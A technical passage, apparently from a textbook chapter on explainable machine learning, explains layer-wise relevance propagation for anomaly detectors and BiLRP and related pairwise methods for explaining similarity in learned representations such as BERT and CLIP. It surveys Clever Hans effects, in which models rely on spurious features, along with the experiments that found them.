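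Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, argue that an anomaly score needs a different network from a class score. A classifier can report an aeroplane if the image matches any one of its aeroplane templates, so it takes a maximum over similarities. An image is an anomaly only if it matches none of the normal templates. If aeroplanes are the normal data, detecting anomalies with a maximum over similarities would require a template for every possible image without an aeroplane. It is far easier to take the minimum distance to the normal templates, because if the nearest template is far away, they all are. Bley and colleagues credit this work with uncovering the combination of distances and pooling that the clustering networks later extended.

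### The network inside a density model

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a smooth bump on every training point and adds up the bumps, so the total is high where normal data are dense. A one-class support vector machine keeps only some of the training points, called support vectors, and gives each of them a weight. With Gaussian bumps, both detectors compute

$$g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp(-\gamma \|x-u_j\|^2) ,$$

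up to a constant factor. Here $u_j$ are the stored points and $\alpha_j$ their weights, which add up to 1 and are all equal in KDE. The constant γ, which has nothing to do with the γ-rule, sets how quickly the bumps fall off. A low value of $g$ indicates an anomaly.

This formula is already a network that computes similarities and adds them up. Kauffmann and colleagues use it to explain why a point is normal, but they trace the explanation back only to the stored points, not to the features. They stop there because, when a point lies exactly on a stored point, the similarity is at its highest and falls off equally in every direction, so no feature deserves more credit than another.

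Anomalies are different because $g$ approaches zero far from the data. The most extreme anomalies would have almost no score to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore require a measure of outlierness that is never negative and keeps growing like a power of the distance as a point moves away. The negative logarithm of $g$ meets both conditions:

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log g(x) = \mathrm{smin}_j\Big\{\|x-u_j\|^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\alpha_j\Big\} .$$

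The logarithm turns the sum of bumps into the soft minimum used in clustering, with stiffness γ. Dividing by γ only puts the score in units of squared distance. The new network has a layer that computes squared distances, each increased by a constant that depends on the weight, followed by a pooling neuron. It ranks points exactly as the original detector does.

For example, let the stored points be (0, 0) and (3, 0), each with weight one half, and let γ = 0.5. The squared distances from them to the point (1, 2) are 5 and 8. Its density is $\tfrac{1}{2}(e^{-2.5}+e^{-4}) \approx 0.050$, and its score is about 5.98. Moving the point to (1, 10) adds 96 to both squared distances and therefore to the score, which becomes about 101.98. The density falls to about $7 \times 10^{-23}$, which is hard to tell from zero.

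The transformation depends on the kernel. For the t-Student kernel, whose bumps have heavier tails, the score is proportional to the reciprocal of $g$. The pooling is then a harmonic mean, which also depends mostly on the smallest distances.

One detector can thus have two network forms, one for similarities and one for distances. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, warn that such forms may not be unique and that the LRP explanation depends on which one is used. Because both forms match the detector exactly, choosing between them requires a separate argument, like the one above about what makes something an anomaly.

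### From the score to the features

The pooling rule is the same as for clusters, so each stored point receives $R_j = p_j\, o(x)$, where $p_j$ is the fraction of $g$ that comes from its bump. In the example, the fractions are 0.818 and 0.182, so (0, 0) receives 4.89 and (3, 0) receives 1.09.

Unlike in the clustering networks, the next layer is not linear, so the relevance has to pass through the squared distance itself. The rule divides it in proportion to the squared differences:

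$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i-u_{ij})^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2}\, R_j .$$

The reference point is the stored point, where the squared distance and its gradient are both zero, so a first-order Taylor expansion there would assign zero relevance to every feature. Kauffmann and colleagues instead integrate the gradient along the line from the stored point to $x$. A second-order expansion gives the same rule and is exact because the squared distance is a sum of one quadratic term per feature.

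The point (1, 2) differs from (0, 0) by 1 and 2, so the squared differences are 1 and 4, and $x_2$ receives four fifths of the 4.89. It differs from (3, 0) by 2 on both axes, so the 1.09 splits equally. In total, $x_1$ receives about 1.52 and $x_2$ about 4.46. The second feature receives more because its value is 2, while both stored points have the value 0 there. No feature can receive negative relevance under this rule, so one that looks perfectly normal receives zero and doesn't count as evidence against the anomaly.

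A point lying exactly on (0, 0) doesn't differ from it in any feature, but still has a score of 1.36 because half of the weight belongs to the other stored point. To avoid assigning such a remainder to the features, the 2018 version of the rule lets a stored point pass on at most its fraction $p_j$ times its squared distance. In the example, (0, 0) would pass on 4.09 instead of 4.89, and the remaining 0.80 would go to no feature, much like the relevance that biases keep.

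The gradient is a poor substitute for these rules. At (1.5, 0), halfway between the stored points, the score is 2.25, but both slopes are zero because a small step to either side brings the point closer to one of the stored points. Sensitivity analysis therefore finds no relevant feature, while the propagation rules assign the whole 2.25 to $x_1$, the only feature in which the point differs from the normal data.

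### Tests on photographs and comments

The usual perturbation test doesn't suit anomalies, because removing pixels can make an image look even stranger. Kauffmann and colleagues adapted the test by setting a pixel's differences from all stored points to zero at once. No real image could produce these differences, since a pixel can't equal several different values, but the network can still compute a score from them. As the test zeroes the differences for more pixels, the score must fall to that of a normal point.

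The test used small photographs from CIFAR-10 and a one-class support vector machine trained on 30,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels. Removing pixels in the order given by the propagation rules lowered the score faster than five alternatives: the squared gradient, the squared difference from the nearest stored point, the squared difference from the average, an edge detector and a random order. With exponential kernels, such as the Gaussian, the nearest-point baseline tended towards the same performance as the rules. The test also favours the rules, because it removes the same squared differences that they use to divide the score. It shows that the heatmaps describe the detector, but it does not test whether the detector responds to real defects.

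In another experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a detector on neutral online comments, recording only which words each one contained, and applied it to personal attacks. In a sarcastic insult that began with "Fantastic!", that word received the most relevance. It stood out only because it is rare in neutral comments, as the detector can't recognise sarcasm. The absence of common words such as "the" and "to" also received relevance because it made the comment differ from typical ones.

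### Autoencoders and deep one-class models

Many detectors score a new point without comparing it with stored examples. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. A deep one-class model maps the input to a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and learns to keep this vector close to a fixed centre for normal data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) expresses both as networks that end in a squared distance, so the same rules can explain them.

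| Detector | Anomaly score | Equivalent network |
|---|---|---|
| KDE | soft minimum of $\|x-x_j\|^2$ | squared distances → soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | $\|x-r(x)\|^2$ | squared distance to the reconstruction $r(x)$ |
| Deep one-class | $\|\phi(x)\|^2$ | linear and ReLU layers → linear layer → squared distance |
| Average of all three | mean of the standardised scores | the three networks side by side → average |

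For the autoencoder, the rule treats the reconstruction as a constant, so the relevance of a pixel is its squared reconstruction error. This takes little compute but ignores how the reconstruction itself depends on the input. A scratch in one corner of an image may spoil the reconstruction of another corner, and the heatmap will then mark the corner where the error appeared instead of the scratch that caused it.

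In the deep model, each output feature of the squared distance first receives its own square as relevance. The basic rule then distributes this relevance among the inputs to the last linear layer in proportion to their contributions. For instance, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, the output's relevance is 16, and the inputs receive 12 and 4. Each input therefore receives the square of its contribution (9 or 1) plus 3, which is half of the cross term 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. The γ-rule carries the relevance through the remaining layers to the pixels.

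Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, train a deep one-class model whose output is itself a heatmap, so the explanation needs no backward pass. This requires a new model, whereas propagation explains a detector that is already in use.

### Right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators later found that he was responding to unintended gestures by his trainer or other people. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model gives right answers for a reason that will not hold outside its test data. Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal it because the answers are right.

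Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the effect in KDE, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. They used two image datasets in which the location of each anomaly is known. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, added stripes or rotation. Comparing each corrupted digit with the original shows which pixels changed. MVTec contains photographs of 15 types of product and material, with manufacturing defects that people marked pixel by pixel.

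The three detectors differed in the data they used as well as in their structure. The deep model used features from networks already trained on other images (a network trained on handwritten letters for MNIST-C, and VGG-16 for MVTec). Its last layer was also tuned on a validation set that included some anomalies, while KDE and the autoencoder were tuned only on normal images.

The AUC measured detection accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image, so guessing gives 50%. The autoencoder was best or tied for best on 12 of the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C, and the deep model was best on 13 of the 15 types in MVTec. The average AUC on MVTec was about 88% for the deep model, 64% for KDE and 63% for the autoencoder.

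Kauffmann and colleagues measured explanation accuracy as the cosine similarity between each heatmap and the true anomaly, which is 1 for proportional maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The Clever Hans score is the AUC minus this similarity, with both on a scale of 100. The table gives the six cases from which they took their example images.

| Detector | Images | AUC | Similarity | Clever Hans score | True anomaly | Main relevance in the example |
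|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | digits, dotted line | 68.5 | 36.6 | 31.9 | dotted line | the line and the whole digit |
| KDE | wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 | small holes | wood grain |
| Autoencoder | digits, edges only | 100.0 | 58.6 | 41.4 | digit's interior turned black | outline of the digit |
| Autoencoder | bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 | dirt in the centre | fine details near the rim |
| Deep one-class | digits, stripes | 100.0 | 40.3 | 59.7 | stripes at the border | edges of the stripes |
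| Deep one-class | zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 | open zipper | edge of the fabric |

The deep model, the most accurate detector on MVTec, also had the most severe mismatches, with the highest score, 76.0, on toothbrushes. All three detectors had an AUC of 100% on the striped digits, so AUC could not distinguish them, although their heatmaps were clearly different.

The individual scores are harder to interpret than the examples. A detector with random predictions and a useless heatmap would score about 50, so a moderately high score alone isn't evidence of a Clever Hans effect. Cosine similarity also depends on the size of the defect. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has a similarity of 0.5 to a defect that covers a quarter of it, but only 0.1 to one that covers a hundredth. A mismatch between the heatmap and the defect could also come from the explanation instead of the detector, particularly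 for the autoencoder, where the rule ignores how the model produces the reconstruction.

Kauffmann and colleagues support their reading by tracing the mismatches to the structure of each detector. With many features, the distances from a new point to the training points become nearly equal. The KDE score is then approximately the squared distance to the average training image plus a constant, and its shares $p_j$ are nearly equal too. Under the distance rule, each feature receives roughly

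$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (x_i-x_{ij})^2 = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_i ,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ are the feature's average and variance over the $N$ training images. A pixel that varies a lot among normal images thus receives relevance even if its value is exactly average. This fits the examples, since the grain varies between pieces of wood and the strokes vary between digits.

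The autoencoder fails when its reconstruction is unlike any normal image, because the difference between input and reconstruction then reveals little about the anomaly. It can also reproduce a defect more easily than normal detail, as it did with the dirt in the bottle. The deep model's features come from networks that learned to ignore variation irrelevant to their original task, which may include some defects. Liznerski and colleagues used their own heatmaps to find a related weakness in deep one-class models, which can rely on watermarks.

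Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from the detectors, whereas in supervised learning it usually comes from accidental correlations in the data. Ruff and colleagues, however, attribute KDE's high accuracy on wood to a correlation between the grain and the defects in the test images. The two accounts are compatible, because the detector's structure explains why it responds to the grain and the correlation explains why this response gives the right answers.

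Changing the images gives better evidence for the diagnosis. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that a similar distance-based detector relied on fine image detail. When a different resizing method smoothed that detail away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

As a remedy, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) put the three detectors' scores on a common scale and average them. On MVTec, the combined detector had a lower AUC than the deep model but also a lower Clever Hans score, and its heatmaps overlapped the true defects more often than those of the single detectors. They expect it to generalise better, but they did not test it on defects or conditions outside the benchmark.

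### The scale of the features

Distances, and explanations based on them, depend on the units of the features. Suppose $x_1$ in the worked example is a length in centimetres. In millimetres, the point becomes (10, 2) and the stored points become (0, 0) and (30, 0). If γ stays the same, the share of $x_1$ in the score rises from 25% to 96%, although the object hasn't changed. The explanation is still correct for the detector, whose score has changed in the same way, but it will mislead anyone who takes it as an account of what is wrong with the object.

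Poor scaling can badly degrade the detector itself. Ruff and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine to find thyroid disease in 3,772 records with six measurements each. Its best validation AUC was 83.9% with the raw measurements and 98.6% after they rescaled each one by its median and spread. The validation data contained only nine anomalies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the detector with rescaled measurements also reached 99.2% on separate test data.

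Rescaling by the spread in the training data can also distort an explanation. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon trained detectors on images with a digit of one class on the left and a blank panel on the right. They compared the one-class support vector machine with a normal distribution, which divides each pixel's squared difference from the mean by its variance. When they put wrong digits in both panels, the support vector machine assigned relevance to both. The normal distribution assigned little relevance to the left panel, because the right panel had been blank throughout training and any ink there added a very large amount to the score.

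They conclude that a learned scale should not override the input space's natural scale. That works for pixels, which all measure brightness, but a blood test result and a patient's age have no natural common scale, so someone has to choose one.

The plain distance isn't always the best choice, even for pixels. To make KDE less sensitive to the wood grain, Ruff and colleagues used a distance that in effect blurs the images horizontally before comparing them. The average similarity between the heatmaps and the true defects rose from 0.34 to 0.38, but the AUC fell from 94.7% to 87%. They consider the lower AUC a more realistic estimate of the detector's performance on new images. The drop is consistent with the grain having helped detection on this test set, but the blur may also have hidden some real defects. Most of the mismatch between the heatmaps and the defects remains.

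## Explaining similarity and learned representations

Clustering models and anomaly detectors produce a score that LRP can divide among the input features once the models are rewritten as networks. Many networks that learn without labels have no such score. They turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding, for other models to use. LRP could explain each number, since each is the output of a neuron, but the numbers have no predefined meanings. A typical sentence encoder outputs 768 of them, so explaining them all would produce 768 heatmaps for a single sentence.

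Representations become meaningful when one compares them. A search engine, for example, can look for documents whose representations are close to that of the query. A common measure of closeness is the dot product,

$$y(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x') ,$$

where $\phi_m(x)$ is the $m$-th of the $h$ numbers that represent $x$. This is a single score, and a person can judge whether the reasons for it make sense. It also matters beyond search. As Kauffmann and colleagues point out in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a support vector machine trained on representations computes a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and its training examples. If two X-rays are similar for a bad reason, a diagnosis based on their representations may be wrong for the same reason.

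### Why similarity needs pairs of features

Suppose a text has only two features, the number of times it contains "doctor" and the number of times it contains "physician". Model A uses the two counts as the representation. Model B averages the counts and outputs the average twice, so it treats the words as synonyms. For two texts that contain each word once, both models compute a similarity of 2. Multiplying out the dot product gives the contribution of each pair of words:

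| Word in first text | Word in second text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | doctor | 1 | 0.5 |
| doctor | physician | 0 | 0.5 |
| physician | doctor | 0 | 0.5 |
| physician | physician | 1 | 0.5 |

For both models, the contributions that involve "doctor" in the first text add up to 1, as do those for each other word in either text. A heatmap with one value per word would therefore be identical for the two models. But when one text contains only "doctor" and the other only "physician", model A computes a similarity of 0 and model B computes 0.5.

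### BiLRP

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this decomposition to deep networks. Their method, BiLRP, assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each input. Its propagation rule sends relevance from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons in the layer below:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \left(\frac{a_j \tilde{w}_{jk}}{\sum_l a_l \tilde{w}_{lk}}\right) \left(\frac{a'_{j'} \tilde{w}_{j'k'}}{\sum_l a'_l \tilde{w}_{lk'}}\right) R_{kk'} , \qquad \tilde{w} = w + \gamma w^+ .$$

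The activations $a$ belong to the first input and $a'$ to the second, so this is the γ-rule applied to both inputs at once. Eberle and colleagues derive it with deep Taylor decomposition, modelling $R_{kk'}$ as the product of two ReLU activations and a constant. Both activations are zero at their reference point, which removes the single-neuron terms from the expansion and leaves only the terms for pairs.

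A layer with 10,000 neurons has 100 million pairs, so nobody would want to apply this rule directly. Fortunately, the result is exactly the same if one runs ordinary LRP on each input separately and combines the explanations at the end:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)}(x)\; R_{i'}^{(m)}(x') .$$

Here $R_i^{(m)}(x)$ is the relevance of feature $i$ when LRP explains only $\phi_m(x)$. For each embedding dimension, BiLRP runs one LRP pass per input and multiplies every relevance from one input by every relevance from the other, which gives a table (an outer product). It then adds up the $h$ tables. This takes $2h$ backward passes in total, and the results for one input can be reused in its other comparisons.

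Conservation carries over from LRP. If every pass conserves relevance, the entries of the $m$-th table add up to $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$, and all the tables together add up to $y$. Eberle and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks without biases. Biases can absorb relevance, and the losses for the two inputs compound. If biases absorb half of the relevance for each input, only a quarter of the similarity reaches the pairs.

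The two-neuron network from the first section, with weights (2, −2) and (−1, 4), can serve as an encoder with $h = 2$. It represents the input (3, 1) as (4, 1) and the input (2, 1) as (2, 2), so their similarity is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. Under the basic rule, the first neuron's output divides into 6 and −2 for the first input and into 4 and −2 for the second. The second neuron's output divides into −3 and 4, and into −2 and 4. The sum of the outer products is

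$$\begin{pmatrix} 24 & -12 \\ -8 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -12 \\ -8 & 16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 30 & -24 \\ -16 & 20 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

with the features of the first input in the rows and those of the second in the columns. The four entries add up to 10, but the largest is three times the score, because multiplying the relevances also magnifies the cancellation between them. With γ = 1 the entries shrink to 13.2, −4.8, −3.2 and 4.8. Letting γ grow without limit leaves 8 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

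The 4 in the first table is positive because the second feature lowers the first neuron's output in both inputs, and the product of two negative values is positive. A positive value for a pair thus means that its two features mostly move the representations in the same direction, whether up or down.

With γ = 0, BiLRP gives the same result as Hessian × Product, which multiplies the two features by the second derivative of the similarity with respect to both. Likewise, LRP's basic rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input for individual features, and both methods are noisy in deep networks.

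### Tests on digits, photographs and historical tables

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits until it made almost no errors, and took the matching digits as the true explanation. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 agreed with this explanation better than Hessian × Product, which produced spurious negative values, and much better than two simpler baselines. The test assumes implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation, which LRP doesn't meet in general. A network might also reach the right count through wrong pairs that cancel out, and then a correct explanation of how it works would score badly.

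Eberle and colleagues' next models compared photographs by their VGG-16 activations. For images of 128 × 128 pixels, the last layer before the classifier has 8,192 activations, so explaining one pair would take 16,384 backward passes. They reduced this to 200 by adding a random projection to 100 dimensions. The explanations showed the model matching the eyes of two birds and the front parts of two aeroplanes. They also showed it mistakenly matching a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head and failing to match two cats in a cluttered scene.

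Explanations can also help researchers choose a layer for a new task. On pictures of faces, the similarity at the last layer came from the eyes or nose alone, while the similarity at a middle layer (layer 17) drew on much more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had discarded too much information. Results from classifiers trained on the two layers supported this. On a dataset with 605 people, accuracy was 62% with the middle layer and 19% with the last.

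Eberle and colleagues found that a representation of video frames can seem invariant to movement partly because it responds to objects that don't move. A good representation should change little when an object moves or turns. To measure this, they divided the average similarity of neighbouring frames by the average over all pairs of frames. The ratio rose from 2.3 in an early layer to 4.0 in the last. But in a clip of a corner kick, a good part of the similarity came from the stationary corner flag, and in a golf clip some came from a small red object in the grass.

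A collection of astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century motivated the work. Historians want to know which books contain the same numerical tables, but labelling pairs of tables by hand is slow. Eberle and colleagues built a network that detects digits and counts pairs of neighbouring digits, and compared it with VGG-16 on two tables with identical content. BiLRP showed that their network matched the right digits, even at different positions on the page, while VGG-16 matched digits indiscriminately and relied partly on the table borders. They conclude that this single pair of tables was enough to establish which model was better. One pair can expose a flaw such as the reliance on borders, but it is much weaker evidence that the other model has no flaws. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) later applied BiLRP to historical sources,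 using the basic rule for each pass.

### Which words make sentences similar

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, applied BiLRP to transformers that encode sentences. They treated attention weights and normalisation factors as constants in the LRP passes. With 768 embedding dimensions, explaining a pair of sentences takes 1,536 passes, or about two minutes on the graphics card they used.

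Researchers tested BiLRP on a task similar to digit matching, in which they trained a version of BERT, a widely used text encoder, to count the nouns that two sentences share. The average cosine similarity between the explanation and the true noun pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for Hessian × Product, and 0.67 for a direct comparison of the encoder's token embeddings (a token is a word or part of a word). In a perturbation test on ordinary sentences, the tokens that BiLRP ranked highest restored a sentence's full representation fastest. This result supports the ranking of single tokens but not of token pairs, because the test first sums each token's relevance over the other sentence.

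Vasileiou and Eberle then asked what similarity depends on across 1,379 pairs of English sentences with human similarity ratings. They grouped the relevance by part of speech for three models:

| Model | Correlation with human ratings | Most relevant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first token only | 0.20 | noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–separator |
| BERT, average over tokens | 0.47 | separator–separator, then noun–noun and noun–verb |
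| SBERT, trained for similarity | 0.85 | noun–noun, noun–separator, noun–verb |

The separator token marks the end of a sentence and has no meaning of its own. In the averaged BERT model, the match between the two separators was the largest contribution, although it occurs in every comparison. This contribution was much smaller in SBERT, which also gave considerable relevance to pairs of verbs and to nouns with adjectives. Vasileiou and Eberle describe the resulting notion of similarity as a "bag of interactions". The best and worst models still relied on much the same types of pair, so parts of speech alone explain little of the gap in accuracy between them.

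Individual explanations show simple word matching more directly. Models without training for similarity gave high relevance to identical tokens, and one matched "two" with "three". In biomedical texts, BERT and SBERT relied on pairs such as "leukemia–leukemia" and "cancer–cancers". This works when two sentences are about the same thing, but not when they share vocabulary and say different things. BERT, SBERT and SGPT were all less accurate on dissimilar sentences, although SGPT's top pairs included the names of gene-regulating molecules. Vasileiou and Eberle take SGPT's top pairs as a sign of better biomedical matching, but some, like "regulated–of", don't obviously support that.

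A multilingual BERT model did worse when one sentence was in English and the other was a translation. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.25 to 0.36 for mixed pairs, compared with 0.47 to 0.59 for single-language pairs. For English–German, noun pairs and verb pairs lost relevance, which suggests the model had trouble matching content words across the two languages.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, reached pairwise explanations by another route. (A Siamese encoder processes both inputs with the same network.) They generalised Integrated Gradients to two inputs. With reference inputs $r$ and $r'$, the pair $(i, i')$ receives

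$$A_{ii'} = (x_i - r_i) \Big( \sum_{m} J_{mi}(x)\, J_{mi'}(x') \Big) (x'_{i'} - r'_{i'}) ,$$

where $J_{mi}(x)$ is the average slope of $\phi_m$ with respect to feature $i$ along the line from $r$ to $x$. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that this has the same form as BiLRP, a product of two matrices with one row per embedding dimension. One method fills the matrices by averaging gradients and the other by propagation rules.

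The two methods give the same result in a ReLU network without biases if the reference is zero and BiLRP uses the basic rule. The gradient is then constant along the line, so averaging it changes nothing, and the example above would again give 30, −24, −16 and 20. In a transformer, the gradient varies along the line, so the results differ.

The values $A_{ii'}$ add up to

$$y(x,x') - y(r,x') - y(x,r') + y(r,r') ,$$

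which equals the similarity only if the reference inputs have zero similarity to everything. Möller and colleagues ensured this by subtracting the reference's representation from all others and replacing cosine similarity, which is undefined for a zero vector, with the dot product. The changed model needs fine-tuning, and the best one had a correlation of 0.859 with human ratings, compared with 0.876 for the best standard model. The explanation is therefore exact, but for a slightly different model from the one people use.

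The method can also take a lot of computation. In the best model tested, 50 steps along the line were enough to explain the similarity in terms of activations at the ninth layer, with an error of about 0.005. The seventh layer required 1,000 steps, and for the lowest layers the error had not begun to converge after 2,500. Every step requires the gradients of all embedding dimensions, which BiLRP computes only once.

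Möller and colleagues call their attributions "provably correct" because they add up to the prediction. But as with heatmaps, a correct sum doesn't show that the right pairs get the credit. As in Vasileiou and Eberle's results, nouns and verbs dominated the strongest pairs. A short list of top pairs can be misleading, however. The strongest 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Getting the standard deviation below five points required including 78% of all pairs.

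### Image–text encoders

CLIP is a widely used model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar representations. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends integrated Jacobians to such models without changing or retraining them. It uses a black image and a row of padding tokens as references. Their similarity to other inputs is only roughly zero, so the attributions add up to approximately the similarity being explained.

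One test checked whether the image patch most relevant to a word lay inside the box that people had drawn around the object. For OpenAI's original CLIP, it did in 79% of cases on a standard set of captioned photographs, compared with 55% for the best baseline. When a photograph contained two different objects, the word for one had negative relevance with the other in 66% of cases, so the model penalises mismatches as well as rewarding matches. About half of the clear failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields.

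A low score on this test may mean that CLIP has not linked the word and the object, or that the explanation is wrong. Fine-tuning one of the models on similar photographs raised its score from 63% to 83% with the explanation method unchanged, which suggests that much of the problem was in the model. The score is also harder to interpret because Moeller and colleagues explain the similarity in terms of activations near the top of each encoder, where the activations at one patch also contain information from other patches.

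*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) introduces FIxLIP, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. FIxLIP hides random parts of the image and the text, records the similarity each time, and fits a formula with one term per token and one per pair of tokens. Because the encoders work independently, 100 masked images and 100 masked texts yield 10,000 similarity scores from only 200 encoder runs. But 196 image patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs, so in practice the method estimates terms for only some of them.

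In 2026 researchers applied these methods to new problems. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* uses FIxLIP on a medical image–text model, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* uses integrated Jacobians on CLIP to predict where people look while listening to a sentence. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) turn ordinary heatmaps into pairwise explanations by hiding words of the caption and measuring how the relevance of each image patch changes.

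Their test arranges four photographs in a grid and measures how much of the relevance links each word to the right photograph. For CLIP with all four objects in the caption, their best method scored 0.90, integrated Jacobians 0.86 and FIxLIP 0.79. The ordinary heatmaps all scored 0.25, which is chance. They could not score higher because they are the same for every word, so on average a quarter of their relevance falls in the right place. This is the same problem as with "doctor" and "physician". On the larger MetaCLIP-2, the best new method and integrated Jacobians tied at 0.86, but the new method was much faster. Neither this comparison nor that of Moeller and colleagues includes BiLRP, although its formula works just as well with two different encoders.

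### Spurious features in unsupervised models

Kauffmann and colleagues conducted the largest study of learned representations with BiLRP, published as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They looked for Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels. Such a flaw can do more damage in such a model than in a single classifier, because every application built on the model may inherit it.

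For their medical case, they trained a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using representations from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. The data combined 2,597 negative images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 images from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 were positive. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images) was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images, where the classifier wrongly classified 40% of the healthy patients as positive.

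BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because of written annotations on both X-rays, not the lungs. LRP then showed why the classifier produced false alarms. It had learned to treat certain marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19, and the healthy GitHub images had different marks from the NIH ones, so it often classified them as positive. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, where several of the researchers work, traces PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP itself.

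This case is weaker evidence against unsupervised learning than the others. All positive images came from GitHub and most negative ones from the NIH, so any classifier could label most images correctly by telling the sources apart, whatever representation it used. The 40% is also only 10 of the 25 healthy GitHub images in the test set.

The experiments on ordinary photographs have better controls. Kauffmann and colleagues compared four networks with the same architecture: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and one trained on labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by giving similar representations to differently cropped and coloured versions of the same image. For two images of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came from a written logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. For pictures of people holding fish, all three unsupervised models responded to the people and hardly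 at all to the fish.

They then trained classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, and changed the test images so that the spurious feature no longer indicated the class. They inserted a logo into every truck image. For the fish, they kept only images with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

| Representation | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
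|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck results fit the explanations closely, since only the model that relied on text lost much accuracy. The fish results fit less clearly, because the network trained with labels also lost 2 points, so the images with people may be harder. CLIP lost only slightly more, at 2.7 points, and only Barlow Twins lost far more.

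Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effects more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and text and faces are useful for this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to recognise an image from a crop, for which a person in the centre is enough. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

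For anomaly detection, they used MVTec photographs of five types of product and a detector called D2Neighbors, which computes a soft minimum over the distances to the training images. Heatmaps showed that most of the anomaly score came from the real defects and some from the background. To find out what the detector responded to in the background, they divided the score among spatial frequencies as well as pixels. This is possible because the squared distance between two images is the same whether it is computed from pixels or from frequencies. If two neighbouring pixels differ from a training image by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The difference common to both pixels, which is coarse structure, accounts for (3 + 1)²/2 = 8 of it, and the contrast between them, which is fine detail, accounts for (3 − 1)²/2 = 2.

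Much of the unexplained background relevance came from fine detail, produced partly by the crude method used to shrink the photographs. A better resizing method removed this detail and lowered the anomaly scores, which explains the missed defects mentioned in the previous section. The change reduced the detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed defects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.80. It also reduced the F1 score of PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector that compares features from a trained network, from 0.92 to 0.85.

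The repairs were simple and changed the unsupervised model rather than the classifiers built on it. In CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0% on the trucks with logos and stayed at about 85% on the original images. In the anomaly detectors, they blurred the input to remove fine detail. This raised the F1 score with the better resizing method to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore, and slightly improved both detectors on the original images.

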